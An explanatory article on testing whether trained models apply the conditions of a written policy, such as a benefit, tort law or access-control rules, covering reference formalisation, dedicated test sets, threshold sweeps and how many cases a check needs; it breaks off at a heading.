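# Extracting the implicit rules a trained model applies and checking them against written policy

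## What it means for a model to apply a rule other than the written one

Public bodies, banks and online platforms use trained models to decide benefit claims, loan applications and reports about harmful posts. These decisions should follow a written policy, such as a statute, a lending guideline or a set of moderation rules. But a model learns from data how to decide cases, rather than working through the policy clause by clause, so its decisions can match the policy on most cases and depart from it on the rest. Extracting a model's implicit rules means describing how it decides in terms a person can read, so that someone can compare the description with the policy and see where they differ.

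Researchers in AI and law have worked on this problem for three decades with one small fictional benefit. Bench-Capon (1993), in *Neural Networks and Open Texture*, invented it: a payment to pensioners towards the cost of visiting a husband or wife in hospital. A claimant qualifies only by meeting all six of these conditions:

1. The claimant is of pensionable age, 60 for a woman and 65 for a man.
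2. The claimant has paid contributions in four of the last five relevant years.
3. The claimant is the spouse of the patient.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has capital of no more than £3,000.
6. The hospital is less than 50 miles away if the patient is an in-patient, and 50 miles or more away if the patient is an out-patient.

In *Arguments, Rules and Cases in Law*, Steging, Renooij and colleagues rank the conditions by how hard they expected a network to find them. Being a spouse and being absent are yes-or-no facts. Capital has a single cut-off. The contributions condition is met by any four years out of five. The age cut-off depends on sex. Distance comes last, because 30 miles qualifies the spouse of an in-patient but disqualifies the spouse of an out-patient, so neither distance nor patient type is informative without the other.

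### Effective rule and divergence

The list above is the written policy. To check a model against it, someone has to produce a reference policy, a version exact enough to give a verdict (or a set of allowed verdicts) for every case. Steging, Renooij and Verheij (2021), in *Discovering the Rationale of Decisions*, did this for the benefit by writing each condition as a logical formula and joining the six with "and". The age condition, for instance, becomes (female and age ≥ 60) or (male and age ≥ 65). Even this translation changed the policy slightly, because Bench-Capon's original wording admits a claimant with exactly £3,000 and the formula excludes them.

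A model's effective rule describes which decision the model gives for each input. A divergence is a case, or a describable group of cases, in which the model makes a decision the reference policy does not allow. For example, if a model awards the benefit to a woman of 47 who fails the age condition but meets the other five, that is a divergence in one case. If it does the same for all such women between 45 and 59, the divergence is a group of cases. A description of the group is far more useful, since the benefit office can use it to decide whose files to reopen.

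Both definitions concern only decisions, not the reasons for them. A model that does not use age will still refuse a man of 30 with £9,000 in the bank because of his savings, and that refusal is not a divergence. The defect appears only with a man of 30 whose claim meets every other condition.

An effective rule need not be explicitly represented inside the model. *Inexplicit Information* (Cummins, 1986) starts from an anecdote of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's, in which a programmer complains of a rival's chess program, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark predicted the program's play well, but no line of the program had that content. Cummins explains how this could happen. A program might consider its lowest-rated pieces first and go on to a stronger piece only if it finds no good move for a weaker one. Its scoring might also reward aggressive moves, which suits the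 middle of a game. Few moves are aggressive at the start, so the program would find no highly rated move for the weaker pieces and would reach the queen. It would then bring its queen out early, even though its code contains no instruction to do so.

The same holds for a neural network that decides benefit claims. "It ignores age" can accurately describe its decisions even if no component is dedicated to ignoring age. A check can therefore establish that a model diverges from the written policy, and for which claimants, without identifying the mechanism that causes the divergence. Cummins adds that knowing a rule is not enough to be able to execute it, so a language model given the policy text may still be unable to apply it.

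### How the policy reaches the model

A model can get a policy from past decisions, from further training if it is a language model, or from text in a prompt. Any of these methods can leave out part of the policy or add something that isn't in it.

A model trained on past decisions learns to reproduce the verdicts people reached when they applied the policy to cases. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* says that a classifier trained this way "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from similarities and differences among the labelled examples. The model has little chance to learn a condition that seldom affects the verdict in those examples. If a benefit office hardly ever receives claims about out-patients, its files contain almost no evidence that the distance condition reverses for them. The files also contain the caseworkers' mistakes, and Steging and colleagues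 note that real benefit decisions often have a high error rate.

The question labellers are asked also matters. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote four simple codes, including an office dress code and a school meal policy, and collected 20 judgments on each of 2,000 images or comments per code. One group saw the rule and judged whether each item broke it. A second group never saw the rule and judged only whether the features it prohibits, such as high sugar content, were present; the researchers then deduced the violations. The results should have matched, but the second group's answers produced more violations under all four codes, by 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets and by less than 8 for clothing and comments. Models trained on those answers also found too many violations, and they lost about as much accuracy as when the researchers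 corrupted 20 to 40% of the labels.

Balagopalan and colleagues treat the judgments of the people who saw the rule as the target, and suggest that those people gave borderline cases the benefit of the doubt. Someone checking a model against the text could reasonably ask whether that leniency is part of the policy. They would have to determine this from the reference policy, because the labels don't show it.

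In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) fine-tuned a small language model of 3 billion parameters, training it further on worked cases from a simulated purchasing office where a known reference policy defined the right response at every step. The policy required the model to suspend an order when the evidence or permission behind it no longer held, unless a complete alternative set of evidence still supported the order. Every prompt contained the whole policy and a worked example of this exception. On new types of scenario, the trained model's average agreement with the policy was 0.79, against 0.54 for the same model without the training. The two ran at different numerical precision, so some of the gain may not come from training. The trained model still wrongly suspended 26 of 34 orders that had good alternative support. Its training cases had included no alternatives, and models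 trained on an enriched set that did include them made that mistake at most once.

Another rule in Abouzahra's policy forbids certain combinations of orders and requires the model to cut back the last one. Neither training set covered this rule. The fine-tuned models applied it in 0 to 3 of 19 test cases, while two larger models without this training applied it in 13 and 14, using only the prompt. The cause is not certain, because each result comes from a single training run and the enriched cases differed from the originals in several ways at once. Still, a checker should expect overall agreement to rise while the model fails to apply a rule that the training cases left out, even though the rule is still in the prompt.

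The remaining option is to put the policy in the prompt without training the model. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) gave models a conversation and a policy of 16 to 33 rules on average and asked which rules the conversation broke. GPT-5.5, the best overall of ten large models on the main score, identified exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent, 35.3% once the policy included exceptions and conditional requirements, and 12.9% when the researchers rewrote the policy around invented concepts. This scoring is strict because a typical conversation broke five or six rules and a single error fails the case. Of all the rules that either GPT-5.5 or the answer key marked as broken, the two disagreed on about 10%, 15% and 31% in these three settings, respectively. When the rules were independent, a common cause of error was keyword matching, in which the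 model noticed a prohibited phrase but missed that the speaker was quoting or denying it.

The wording of the policy in a prompt can also affect the verdict, independently of its meaning. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) rewrote a safety policy in ways that three annotators certified as preserving its meaning. The rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of the verdicts of four small models, beyond the flips that came from rerunning the same prompt. In three of the four, the rewrite with the largest effect only moved the exceptions to the front. A much larger model showed no excess flips, so this may be mostly a weakness of the cheap models that organisations pick for high-volume work.

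None of this makes either approach the safe choice. OpenAI recommends its prompt-driven model for its flexibility, but acknowledges in *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still perform better.

### Five kinds of divergence

A missing condition is one that the policy contains but the model's decisions do not depend on. Two of the three networks that Bench-Capon first trained awarded the benefit to otherwise qualified claimants of almost any age, and all three did so at any distance from the hospital. Networks can also miss conditions in real law. Steging and colleagues trained networks on Dutch tort law, under which a person must repair damage only if, among other things, the act can be imputed to that person. When only imputability was missing, networks trained on about a third of the possible cases still found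 a duty to repair 87.5% of the time.

An extra condition is a fact that affects the decision although the policy gives it no weight. For example, a model might refuse a fully qualified claimant because of the weekday on the form. Bench-Capon included 52 meaningless fields in his data and ranked all the fields by how strongly a network linked them to an award. Two of the meaningless fields ranked above the claimant's sex. Such a ranking is at most a hint of an extra condition, because a link does not establish that changing the field would change any decision.

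A model with a shifted threshold uses the right fact but the wrong cut-off. After Bench-Capon retrained his networks on better-chosen cases, they accepted women from 45 and men from 50, both fifteen years too early. They also accepted the spouses of out-patients at 40 miles, although the condition begins at 50.

In a wrong interaction, each fact has some influence on the model's output, but the model combines the facts incorrectly. Sex should change the pension age by five years, but in one of the 1993 networks it changed the age by about fifteen. The error could be worse with the distance condition, because a model that always favoured short distances would handle in-patient claims correctly but get every otherwise valid out-patient claim wrong.

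The last kind is a mishandled exception. The fourth condition of the benefit works as an exception, because a person who meets all the others loses the payment if they are absent from the UK. A model that reads claims as free text might fail to apply it to someone who has moved to Spain, or wrongly apply it to someone whose letter mentions two weeks in Spain last spring. Zhang and colleagues often found the second error. Once their policies had exceptions, most models made more mistakes on those than on any other type of rule, commonly because a single phrase resembled the exception's trigger while the rest of the conversation showed that the exception didn't apply.

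Because a claimant must meet every condition, a missing condition can only cause wrongful awards, and an extra one can only cause wrongful refusals. The other three errors can cause either. Claimants have little reason to contest awards, so complaints and appeals will rarely reveal a missing condition.

### From suspicion to a check

High accuracy does not rule out any of the five. A claimant who fails one condition usually fails others too, so a model can ignore a condition and still refuse nearly everyone it should. This is how Bench-Capon's networks scored about 99% with two of the six conditions missing, and he could tell they were missing only because he had written the rule himself.

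A check therefore has to start from the policy. Steging and colleagues propose to measure accuracy, build test cases aimed at particular conditions, and then run the model on them. With the preparation before and the search for unforeseen rules after, the order is this:

1. Turn the written policy into a reference policy, and mark the cases where the text allows more than one answer.
2. Measure how often the model agrees with it on ordinary cases.
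3. For each condition, build a dedicated test set, in which every other condition holds and the decision depends on that one alone.
4. Take facts that should not matter and change them one at a time, which gives counterfactual pairs: two versions of a case that differ in a single fact.
5. Look for rules that nobody thought to test. Fit a readable model, such as a decision tree, to the decisions; ask the model for its own account; read its internal states if there is access to them.
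6. Compare the recovered rules with the reference policy, and confirm each suspected divergence on fresh cases.

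## Turning the written policy into something that can be checked

To build a reference policy, a checker splits the written policy into conditions, names the facts each condition depends on, writes the conditions as logic or as a decision table, and tests the table for gaps and contradictions. Researchers have done this for real benefits, including CalFresh, California's food programme, which the section on benefits covers. Two conditions of the hospital-visit benefit, age and distance, show where this process gets difficult.

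### From sentences to a table

Bench-Capon numbered his conditions, so they are already separate. The age condition depends on the claimant's sex and age, and the distance condition on the type of patient and the distance to the hospital. These facts need more precise definitions than the text gives. A woman may turn 60 between the hospital visit and the claim, so the definition of age must specify the date on which it is measured. Distance needs a starting point, which Bench-Capon did not give. Steging and colleagues assumed it was the claimant's home. Distance also needs a method of measurement, because a hospital can be 48 miles away in a straight line and 55 by road.

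Once the checker has settled those points, both conditions fit in a small table:

| Condition | First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Woman | Under 60 | Not met |
| Age | Woman | 60 or over | Met |
| Age | Man | Under 65 | Not met |
| Age | Man | 65 or over | Met |
| Distance | In-patient | Less than 50 miles | Met |
| Distance | In-patient | 50 miles or more | Not met |
| Distance | Out-patient | Less than 50 miles | Not met |
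| Distance | Out-patient | 50 miles or more | Met |

The table has a gap if some combination of facts matches no row, and a contradiction if some combination matches two rows with different results. A program can look for both by trying every combination. Two sexes and whole-number ages from 0 to 100 give only 202 combinations. But the program can miss problems at values it doesn't try. If the distance rows had read "0 to 49" and "50 to 100", a test using only whole miles would have found no gap, yet a hospital 49.5 miles away would match no row.

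An ordinary program finds structural faults in a set of rules better than a language model does. In *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026), fixed checks found every planted fault, however large the set of rules. With 64 rules, language models succeeded in only 2 or 3 of 10 attempts to find a rule that could never apply.

A table can pass these tests and still misstate the policy. The distance rows above follow the formula that Steging and colleagues wrote. Bench-Capon's original sentence put the hospital "within a certain distance" for an in-patient and "beyond that distance" for an out-patient. On an ordinary reading, a hospital exactly 50 miles away is within 50 miles and not beyond it, so the spouse of an in-patient qualifies and the spouse of an out-patient does not. The table gives the opposite result for both. A model that followed the original sentence would therefore appear to diverge from the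 policy at 50 miles because of an error in the table.

### Conditions that need judgement

Bench-Capon gave every condition of the benefit an exact test to keep his analysis clear. Other policies include conditions that require judgement. *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) separates criteria that rest on knowledge, such as the weight of a bag, from criteria that rest on belief, such as whether a message is intended to cause harm. A table can decide the first kind directly, but for the second, someone has to judge the message before the table can be applied.

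Legal philosophers call a term open-textured when the text leaves its application unsettled in some cases. *Metis AI* (2026) quotes H. L. A. Hart's description of a "core of settled meaning" surrounded by a "penumbra of doubt". If the benefit had been real, even its yes-or-no conditions would have had a penumbra. A claimant who has moved to Spain is plainly absent from the UK, but it is unclear whether one who spends alternate months there is.

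The vagueness may be deliberate. Bix argues in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language* that Hart was mainly giving a policy reason for leaving judges discretion when they apply rules, rather than making a point about the nature of words. If a written policy does leave officials discretion, a reference policy with a single verdict for every case removes it, and legitimate uses of that discretion are then counted as divergences.

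The remedy is to give such cases a set of allowed verdicts. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) treats a single correct decision as justified only when the policy and the facts of the case determine it. They might not if a term is open-textured, a fact is missing, or a rule leaves a choice open. Airline baggage rules, for instance, may give a passenger two free bags without specifying which two. In one case that Xiao and Cai traced, the total came to $1,019 or $949 depending on the choice. Nair and colleagues resolved the ambiguity by telling their program to take the cheapest option. This is sensible, but it amends the task, as Xiao and Cai point out, and a checker who does the same is testing the model against a rule that is not in the airline's policy.

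A case whose set of allowed verdicts includes both award and refusal can never reveal a divergence. The checker should therefore work out the set for each case by applying the whole table under each defensible reading of the doubtful term and keeping the verdicts that result. The claimant who spends alternate months in Spain may get either verdict if the other five conditions hold, but must be refused on any reading if they have £9,000 in savings. A study of Reddit moderation, described in the section on moderation, also evaluates decisions by whether they are defensible instead of whether they match one label.

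Some of the judgement may be checkable. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that where the law requires balancing interests, a program could at least verify that the argument covers every required factor.

### Policy-as-logic

Nair and colleagues built a system that decides cases from a formalised policy. A strong language model (Claude Opus 4.7) reads the policy once and writes it as a logic program, including defaults that hold unless an exception applies. For each case, a second model fills in a form with the relevant facts, without seeing the policy. A solver, an ordinary program, then derives every outcome the rules permit. A checker could use this logic program as its reference policy.

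They tested it on airline fees, income tax, NBA salary rules and workplace messages, and compared it with giving a model the policy and the case in one prompt. They also rewrote every case in six ways meant to preserve its meaning: wordier, paraphrased, with distracting or misleading context, and in a cheerful or frustrated tone. The table gives the range of accuracy across four open-weight models.

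| Task | Direct prompting | Direct, rewritten cases | Policy-as-logic | Policy-as-logic, rewritten cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline fees | 1–38% | 0–27% | 61–100% | 62–98% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 0% | 31% | 24–29% |
| NBA salary rules | 12–39% | 13–39% | 36–50% | 37–48% |
| Workplace messages | 95–96% | 93–95% | 93–97% | 90–94% |

The logic program helped most with the airline fees, where the rules are exact but hard to combine. It didn't help with workplace messages. Those rules are simple, but it is hard to tell whether a message breaks one, and the language model still has to decide that while filling in the form.

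On the tax benchmark, all four models scored exactly 31%, with identical scores at each of three difficulty levels (58%, 28% and 7%). Models of such different sizes are unlikely to make the same mistakes in reading the cases, so the errors more likely come from something they shared, either the logic program or the answer key. Nair and colleagues acknowledge gaps in some of their programs. Xiao and Cai found an error in the benchmark's answer key, but it affects only 27 of the 300 answers, so it could explain at most 9 of the 69 missing percentage points.

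The advantage over direct prompting may also be specific to the models tested. Xiao and Cai prompted three newer models directly on the same benchmark's tax cases, and their answers matched the original key in 65 to 80% of cases. The scoring differed slightly, but the gap is too large for that to matter much. A logic program written by a model is therefore not necessarily a more reliable guide to the policy than the model under test.

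Extracting the facts from text can also introduce errors. One small model recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a US route, so the solver applied the wrong fees even though it worked correctly. A checker can avoid this by choosing the facts first and then writing the case around them, so that the facts given to the reference policy don't have to be extracted from text.

### How a formalisation goes wrong

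A solver guarantees only that it applies the formula correctly. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) notes that whether the formula matches the legislation is a separate problem. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the dangerous errors in model-written legal code were in programs that ran and looked plausible. The model that wrote the code dates from January 2024, and newer models translate better, but a more recent audit found that such errors were common.

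*Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) examined five public policies on who may use which files and services. Each policy exists both as prose and as formal rules, and grants a request if any one rule allows it. One of the researchers and three language models read only the prose and wrote clauses stating which requests a system must always refuse. A program then compared each clause with every request the formal rules grant. Of the clauses that faithfully transcribed an explicit restriction, 16 of the researcher's 23 and 63 of the models' 109 refused something the policy allows.

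A rule other than the one being transcribed permitted 97% of the wrongly refused requests. For example, one sentence reads, "Only members of the sales department can send, view, or search invoices." A clause refusing everyone else would wrongly refuse auditors, because a later rule lets them read invoices. If a reference policy included that clause, every legitimate access by an auditor would be reported as a divergence. All of these restrictions come from two of the five policies, so the rates may not carry over to benefits or lending. Still, the same mistake can occur in any policy where one section restricts what another permits.

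A second kind of error makes the reference policy flag too little. Twelve of the models' 113 clauses covered no request, so they could produce neither detections nor false alarms. One of them restricted registered private receivers of documents, in a system where all 16 private receivers were unregistered.

Spot checks often miss the first error. Sarghaleh and Hazrati calculate that if a clause gives the wrong result for 400 of 600,000 possible requests, a random sample of 1,000 misses the problem about half the time. Their program tried every possible request in a fraction of a second, but they had a formal version of the whole policy to compare with. A checker who has only the text must compare each clause with all the others to find exceptions.

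Answer keys that researchers publish for testing models have similar defects. Xiao and Cai audited nine sets of policy questions. In one, PolicyGuardBench, they found 279 groups of cases that looked identical to the model but had conflicting answers, so no consistent model could match them all. These groups contained 780 of the set's roughly 60,000 cases. In another set, a nursing student in Minnesota asks about qualifying for a benefit restricted to Native Americans. The case appears twice, with only a note that the model never receives to distinguish the copies. The expected answer is "No" for one copy and a question about whether the student is Native American for the other.

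The tax error mentioned earlier occurred because the program that produced the answer key left out the form's instruction to enter zero if a subtotal is negative. In one case, the key listed a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. Correcting the 27 affected answers raised the three models' scores by 5 to 8 percentage points for the same responses.

Matching results can also hide errors. In another tax case, the reference program counted a dependent father twice and left out the taxpayer, but still produced the right total of $4,000 in exemptions. Xiao and Cai chose which parts to inspect and had no domain experts, so their counts are not an estimate of how common such defects are.

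### Telling a divergence from a faulty reference

A reported divergence therefore means that the model and the reference policy disagree, and either may be wrong. Checkers can reduce the risk of attributing the reference policy's errors to the model in several ways, each of which catches different errors.

In double formalisation, two people or models independently write the reference policy, and a program lists the cases where their versions disagree. The program has to compare verdicts because the wording will almost never match. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently formalised the same copyright provisions. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning.

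In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each formalise ten provisions of EU law. Of the 304 pairs of versions with enough in common to compare, about half disagreed on at least one case. A model turned selected disagreements into short stories for a lawyer to read. One story concerned software that sorts people by race for the police. Four versions prohibited it and four did not, and legal commentators disagree on this too, so the case needs more than one allowed verdict. In another story, about a gym contract, one version was plainly wrong because it required two conditions when either was enough.

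Double formalisation cannot reveal an error that both versions share. In the access-control audit, for 15 sentences, everyone who formalised the sentence wrote a faulty clause.

Back-translation compares each formal rule with its source. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*, Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) use a program to turn each rule back into an English sentence, then ask a language model whether the original sentence states that rule. A few fixed checks look for permissions and duties that the formal version lost. Together, these checks sent 75 of 714 sentences to a person for review, including 26 of the 31 that contained real errors. Three of the five they missed had lost a condition. The method also found 109 of 120 rules that the researchers had deliberately made too broad, while checks of structure alone found 11.

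However, back-translation would probably pass the clause about invoices, because that clause restates its sentence accurately. Finding the auditors' exception takes someone who knows the whole policy. Such an expert can help most by deciding concrete cases before seeing the formal version's results. *Law And Order* (2026) used this method to test a formalisation of 26 US tax forms, more than 10,000 lines long, on tax returns that accountants had written independently. Where experts disagree about what the text means, the checker should record both verdicts or ask the body that owns the policy for a ruling.

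If the reference policy is wrong, the checker can often correct it and rescore the model's existing decisions. But if the case lacked a fact or rule that the model needed, those decisions are of no use, and the model has to decide the completed case again.

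## Testing one condition of the policy at a time

In a dedicated test set, failing the tested condition is the only ground for refusing a claimant. If the model makes an award to a claimant who fails that condition, it did not apply the condition correctly.

### Building a dedicated test set

To test the age condition of the hospital-visit benefit, the checker starts with a claimant who comfortably meets the other five conditions. For instance, she has paid all five contributions, is married to the patient, lives in the UK, has £1,000 in savings and is visiting an in-patient 20 miles away. The checker then varies only age and sex. If the claimant had £2,900 in savings, a model with a slightly low capital limit would reject her at every age, and the checker would learn nothing about the age condition. Once the first result is clear, the checker should repeat the test with other qualifying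 values, because a model might apply the age condition to the spouses of in-patients but not to those of out-patients.

Every condition needs its own test set, but some sets are small. The contributions condition depends on five yes-or-no facts, so a checker can try all 32 combinations, 6 of which qualify. *Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (2026) describes a grid for a seven-condition policy, with one to three acceptable values and two to six unacceptable ones for each condition. The unacceptable values include missing fields and a timestamp from the future. The paper also reports running the tests on eight deliberately faulty programs, each of which failed at least one check. A checker can similarly write a program that decides the benefit with one condition left out, and confirm that the test set catches the omission.

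If the model reads claims as text, the text has to convey the intended facts. In *When Should Enterprise Policy Decisions Be Learned*, Han, Kang and colleagues (2026) had two language models read each finished case and recover its facts, then discarded any case where a decisive fact was recovered incorrectly. They also tested whether the wording alone revealed the right action. In one of their seven groups of cases, a simple classifier that saw only the customer's request, without the policy, picked the right action 73% of the time, so a model could do well on those cases without applying the policy.

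### Sweeping a threshold

In a threshold sweep, the checker moves one number through its range, keeps everything else fixed, and records where the decision changes. Bench-Capon swept age from 0 to 100 in steps of five, once for men and once for women, and plotted each network's output, which is near 1 for an award and near 0 for a refusal. A network that followed the policy would jump from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. A flat line near 1 means the network does not use age, and a jump at the wrong age means its threshold has shifted.

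Testing ages in steps of five years locates a cut-off only roughly. If a model refuses a woman of 55 and accepts one of 60, its cut-off could be anywhere from 56 to 60, so the checker should test the ages between one year at a time. The set should also include cases just below, at and just above the policy's own limit, such as £2,999, £3,000 and £3,001 for capital. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) treats this as the standard for tests of ordinary software. If the model and the reference policy disagree at exactly £3,000, the checker should go back to the reference policy, because the original wording and the later formula differ there.

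Automated test generators often test only one side of a policy boundary. *AdaT²* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) generated tests for customer-service agents built on a language model. In each of four domains, the tests covered 71 to 147 policy boundaries, but covered both sides of fewer than a quarter of them. When tests cover only the side where a refund should be refused, an agent that refuses every refund passes them all.

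Some models also give different answers to the same case. When Han and colleagues restarted a model that reasoned before deciding, 3% of its decisions changed on average. The checker should therefore run each value near the limit several times and plot the share of awards. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) summarises data of this kind with an S-shaped curve. The curve's midpoint estimates the effective cut-off, and its width measures how gradually the decisions change. The curve also has a separate error rate for values far from the limit on each side, so that occasional mistakes there do not distort the midpoint.

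If a language model gets its policy from the prompt, the checker can vary the stated limit as well as the case. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, did this with twelve versions of small open models. The prompt showed a model its own answer to a question, gave the probability that the answer was correct, and told the model to withhold it if that probability was below a stated threshold. Moon varied the probability from 20 to 95% and the threshold from 50 to 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means they ignored the threshold and 1 means they followed it exactly. Leading models in an earlier study that Moon cites did withhold more answers as the threshold rose, so this may be largely a weakness of small models. A checker can easily test for it in a model that decides benefit claims by raising the capital limit in the prompt to £5,000 and seeing whether a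 claimant with £4,000 now qualifies.

A model's wrong cut-off can sometimes be traced to its source. *GT-FENG* (2026) compares models' wrong answers about benefit and tax rules with the rules of other states and earlier years, and labels an answer ambiguous if it matches rules that point to different errors. A checker could do the same with a cut-off found by a sweep. A match with last year's limit would suggest, but not prove, that the model learned from outdated files.

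### How a model can miss two conditions and score 99%

Bench-Capon trained his networks on 2,400 cases with 64 facts each, 52 of them irrelevant to the decision. Half the claimants qualified. He divided the other 1,200 equally among the six conditions, so that 200 were certain to fail the age condition, 200 the contributions condition, and so on. He filled in their remaining facts at random. His three networks scored between 98.75 and 99.25% on 2,000 new cases of the same kind, but between 72 and 77% on a test set in which each refused claimant failed exactly one condition.

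In his explanation, a model applies four conditions perfectly and treats age and distance as always satisfied. It correctly decides all 1,200 qualifying cases and the 800 cases built to fail one of its four conditions. Of the other 400 cases, which were built to fail age or distance, it refuses only those that also happen to fail one of the four. If each condition fails by chance half the time, a case meets all four with probability (1/2)⁴ = 1/16. The model therefore makes 400/16 = 25 wrong awards in 2,400 cases, for an accuracy of just over 98.95%.

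Assuming a half understates the problem. In the value ranges that Steging and colleagues list for the benefit, a random claimant meets the contributions condition 6 times in 32 and the capital condition about 3 times in 10, so only about 1 in 71 meets all four conditions. The model would make about 6 wrong awards and score 99.8%, so even an office that demanded 99.5% accuracy would accept a model that ignores age and distance.

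Real claims might reveal a missed condition more clearly. Bench-Capon suggested that people mostly claim when they have some chance of qualifying, so the claims that are refused may fail only one or two conditions, and narrowly. If the model missed a condition, its accuracy on those claims would drop noticeably. He was cautious about this argument because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

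Bench-Capon then retrained the networks on data in which every refusal failed exactly one condition. One network never got much above 80%. The other two rose to about 98% on single-failure cases, and their age and distance curves came much closer to the policy. Their accuracy on ordinary cases hardly changed, with one staying at 99.25% and the other going from 98.90% to 99.00%. Accuracy on ordinary cases therefore did not show whether a network used age and distance.

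### The replication and the Dutch tort-law test

Steging and colleagues repeated the experiment with modern software, generating new data and training new networks 50 times. They also built a large dataset for each of the two troublesome conditions. The age set has 1,000 cases for each combination of 20 ages and two sexes, and every case satisfies all the other conditions. The distance set varies distance and patient type in the same way. The table gives the range of average accuracy across three network designs. "Ordinary" refusals are cases that can fail several conditions, while "single-failure" refusals are cases that fail exactly one.

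| Training data | Ordinary cases | Single-failure cases | Age set | Distance set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 99% | 71–73% | 50–53% | 50% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 94–96% | 86–91% | 84–86% | 75–86% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.8% | 81–83% | 60–65% | 64–67% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99–99.6% | 98–99% | 97–99% | 96–97% |

The scores near 50% in the first row mean different things for the two conditions. Half the claimants in the distance set qualify, so a network that awards the benefit to everyone scores 50%, and these networks awarded it to almost everyone. In the age set only 42.5% qualify, so a score of 50 to 53% suggests that the networks made slight use of age. To interpret any such score, a checker needs to know what a model that ignored the condition would score on the same set.

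The kind of training data had more effect than the amount. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure cases did better on both dedicated sets than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary cases. Their accuracy on ordinary cases was 3 to 5 points lower, but this gap almost disappeared when networks were trained on 50,000 single-failure cases. With that larger set, the age curve also changed at the correct ages, 60 and 65.

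The first row also shows errors that the two dedicated sets do not cover. A network that ignored age and distance completely would wrongly award the benefit in 400 of the 2,400 single-failure cases and score 83%. The networks scored 71 to 73%, so they made more than 200 other mistakes. The contributions condition is a plausible source, because Steging and colleagues report that two later attempts to learn the benefit's rules by other methods had the most trouble with it, but this is a guess because the replication had no dedicated set for that condition.

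When Steging and colleagues reduced the benefit to the age and distance conditions and removed the meaningless facts, networks scored about 98% or more on both dedicated sets, whichever kind of training data they had. The networks could therefore learn these conditions, but they did not learn them from ordinary cases of the full benefit. This is also a reason not to rely on testing a model on one requirement in isolation. In *Confidently Wrong*, every leading model given only the English-language requirement for UK citizenship decided all the cases correctly, while the cheaper GPT-5-nano scored 48.8%. Those perfect scores do not establish that the models will apply the requirement correctly within the whole citizenship policy.

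The second experiment used Dutch tort law, where ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 possible cases. Steging and colleagues trained networks on about a third of these cases, and the networks scored 98 to 99% on ordinary test cases. The dedicated test set for imputability contains 128 cases. In 112 of them the act can be imputed to the person, who must therefore repair the damage, and in the other 16 it cannot. The networks scored 91 to 94% on this set, only a few percentage points more than the 87.5% they would have scored by finding a duty to repair in every case.

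The researchers report an error rate of 87.5% on the 16 non-imputable cases for networks with three hidden layers, but this does not fit their own accuracy table. These networks scored 91.45% on the whole set and made no errors on the imputable cases, which means they got about 68% of the 16 wrong. The 87.5% is an average of the networks' raw outputs, so the accuracy table is probably the better guide to their decisions. Either way, the networks got most of these cases wrong. A checker should report the error rate separately for cases that meet the condition and cases that fail it, so that high overall accuracy does not hide such a result.

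These experiments led Steging and colleagues to the three-step method outlined earlier. They compare it to unit testing, where programmers test each component of a program separately. They use the dedicated sets only if the model's overall accuracy is high enough. That suits a developer, who would replace an inaccurate model anyway. But if a model is already deciding claims, low accuracy is one more reason to find out which condition it gets wrong.

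### How many cases a check needs

Suppose a model is correct except that it grants the benefit from age 60 to both sexes. It errs only on men aged 60 to 64 who meet the other five conditions. If a checker draws every fact uniformly from its range, 5 of the 202 combinations of sex and age are men of 60 to 64. The chance that the contributions, spouse, absence, capital and distance conditions all hold is

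6/32 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 0.30 × 1/2 ≈ 0.0070.

Multiplying this by 5/202 gives an error rate *p* of about 0.00017, or one case in 5,700.

The chance that *n* random cases all miss the error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *n* gives the number of cases needed for a 95% chance of meeting at least one error:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For this model, *n* is about 17,000. If the checker uses only cases that satisfy the other five conditions and draws just age and sex at random, *p* rises to 5/202 and *n* falls to about 120. The checker can cover the whole error with five cases by testing one man of each age from 60 to 64.

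An overall score on a dedicated set can still hide this error. The age set in the replication uses only multiples of five, so the error appears only for men aged exactly 60. The faulty model would get all of those men wrong and still score 97.5% on the set. A plot of decisions by age and sex would show the problem immediately.

The same formula also limits what a check can establish when it finds no divergence. If *n* random cases contain none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence, because ln(0.05) is close to −3. Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that no trial participant experienced, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30. If an office decides 100,000 claims a year and finds no divergence in a random sample of 300, up to 1% of its decisions, or 1,000 a year, may still be wrong.

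The bound applies only to the population that the checker sampled. Getting 300 correct decisions on a set built to test the age condition does not bound the error rate among real claims, where other conditions also matter. Running one claim 300 times does not bound it either, because that tests only one set of facts.

### Training on the cases the model gets wrong

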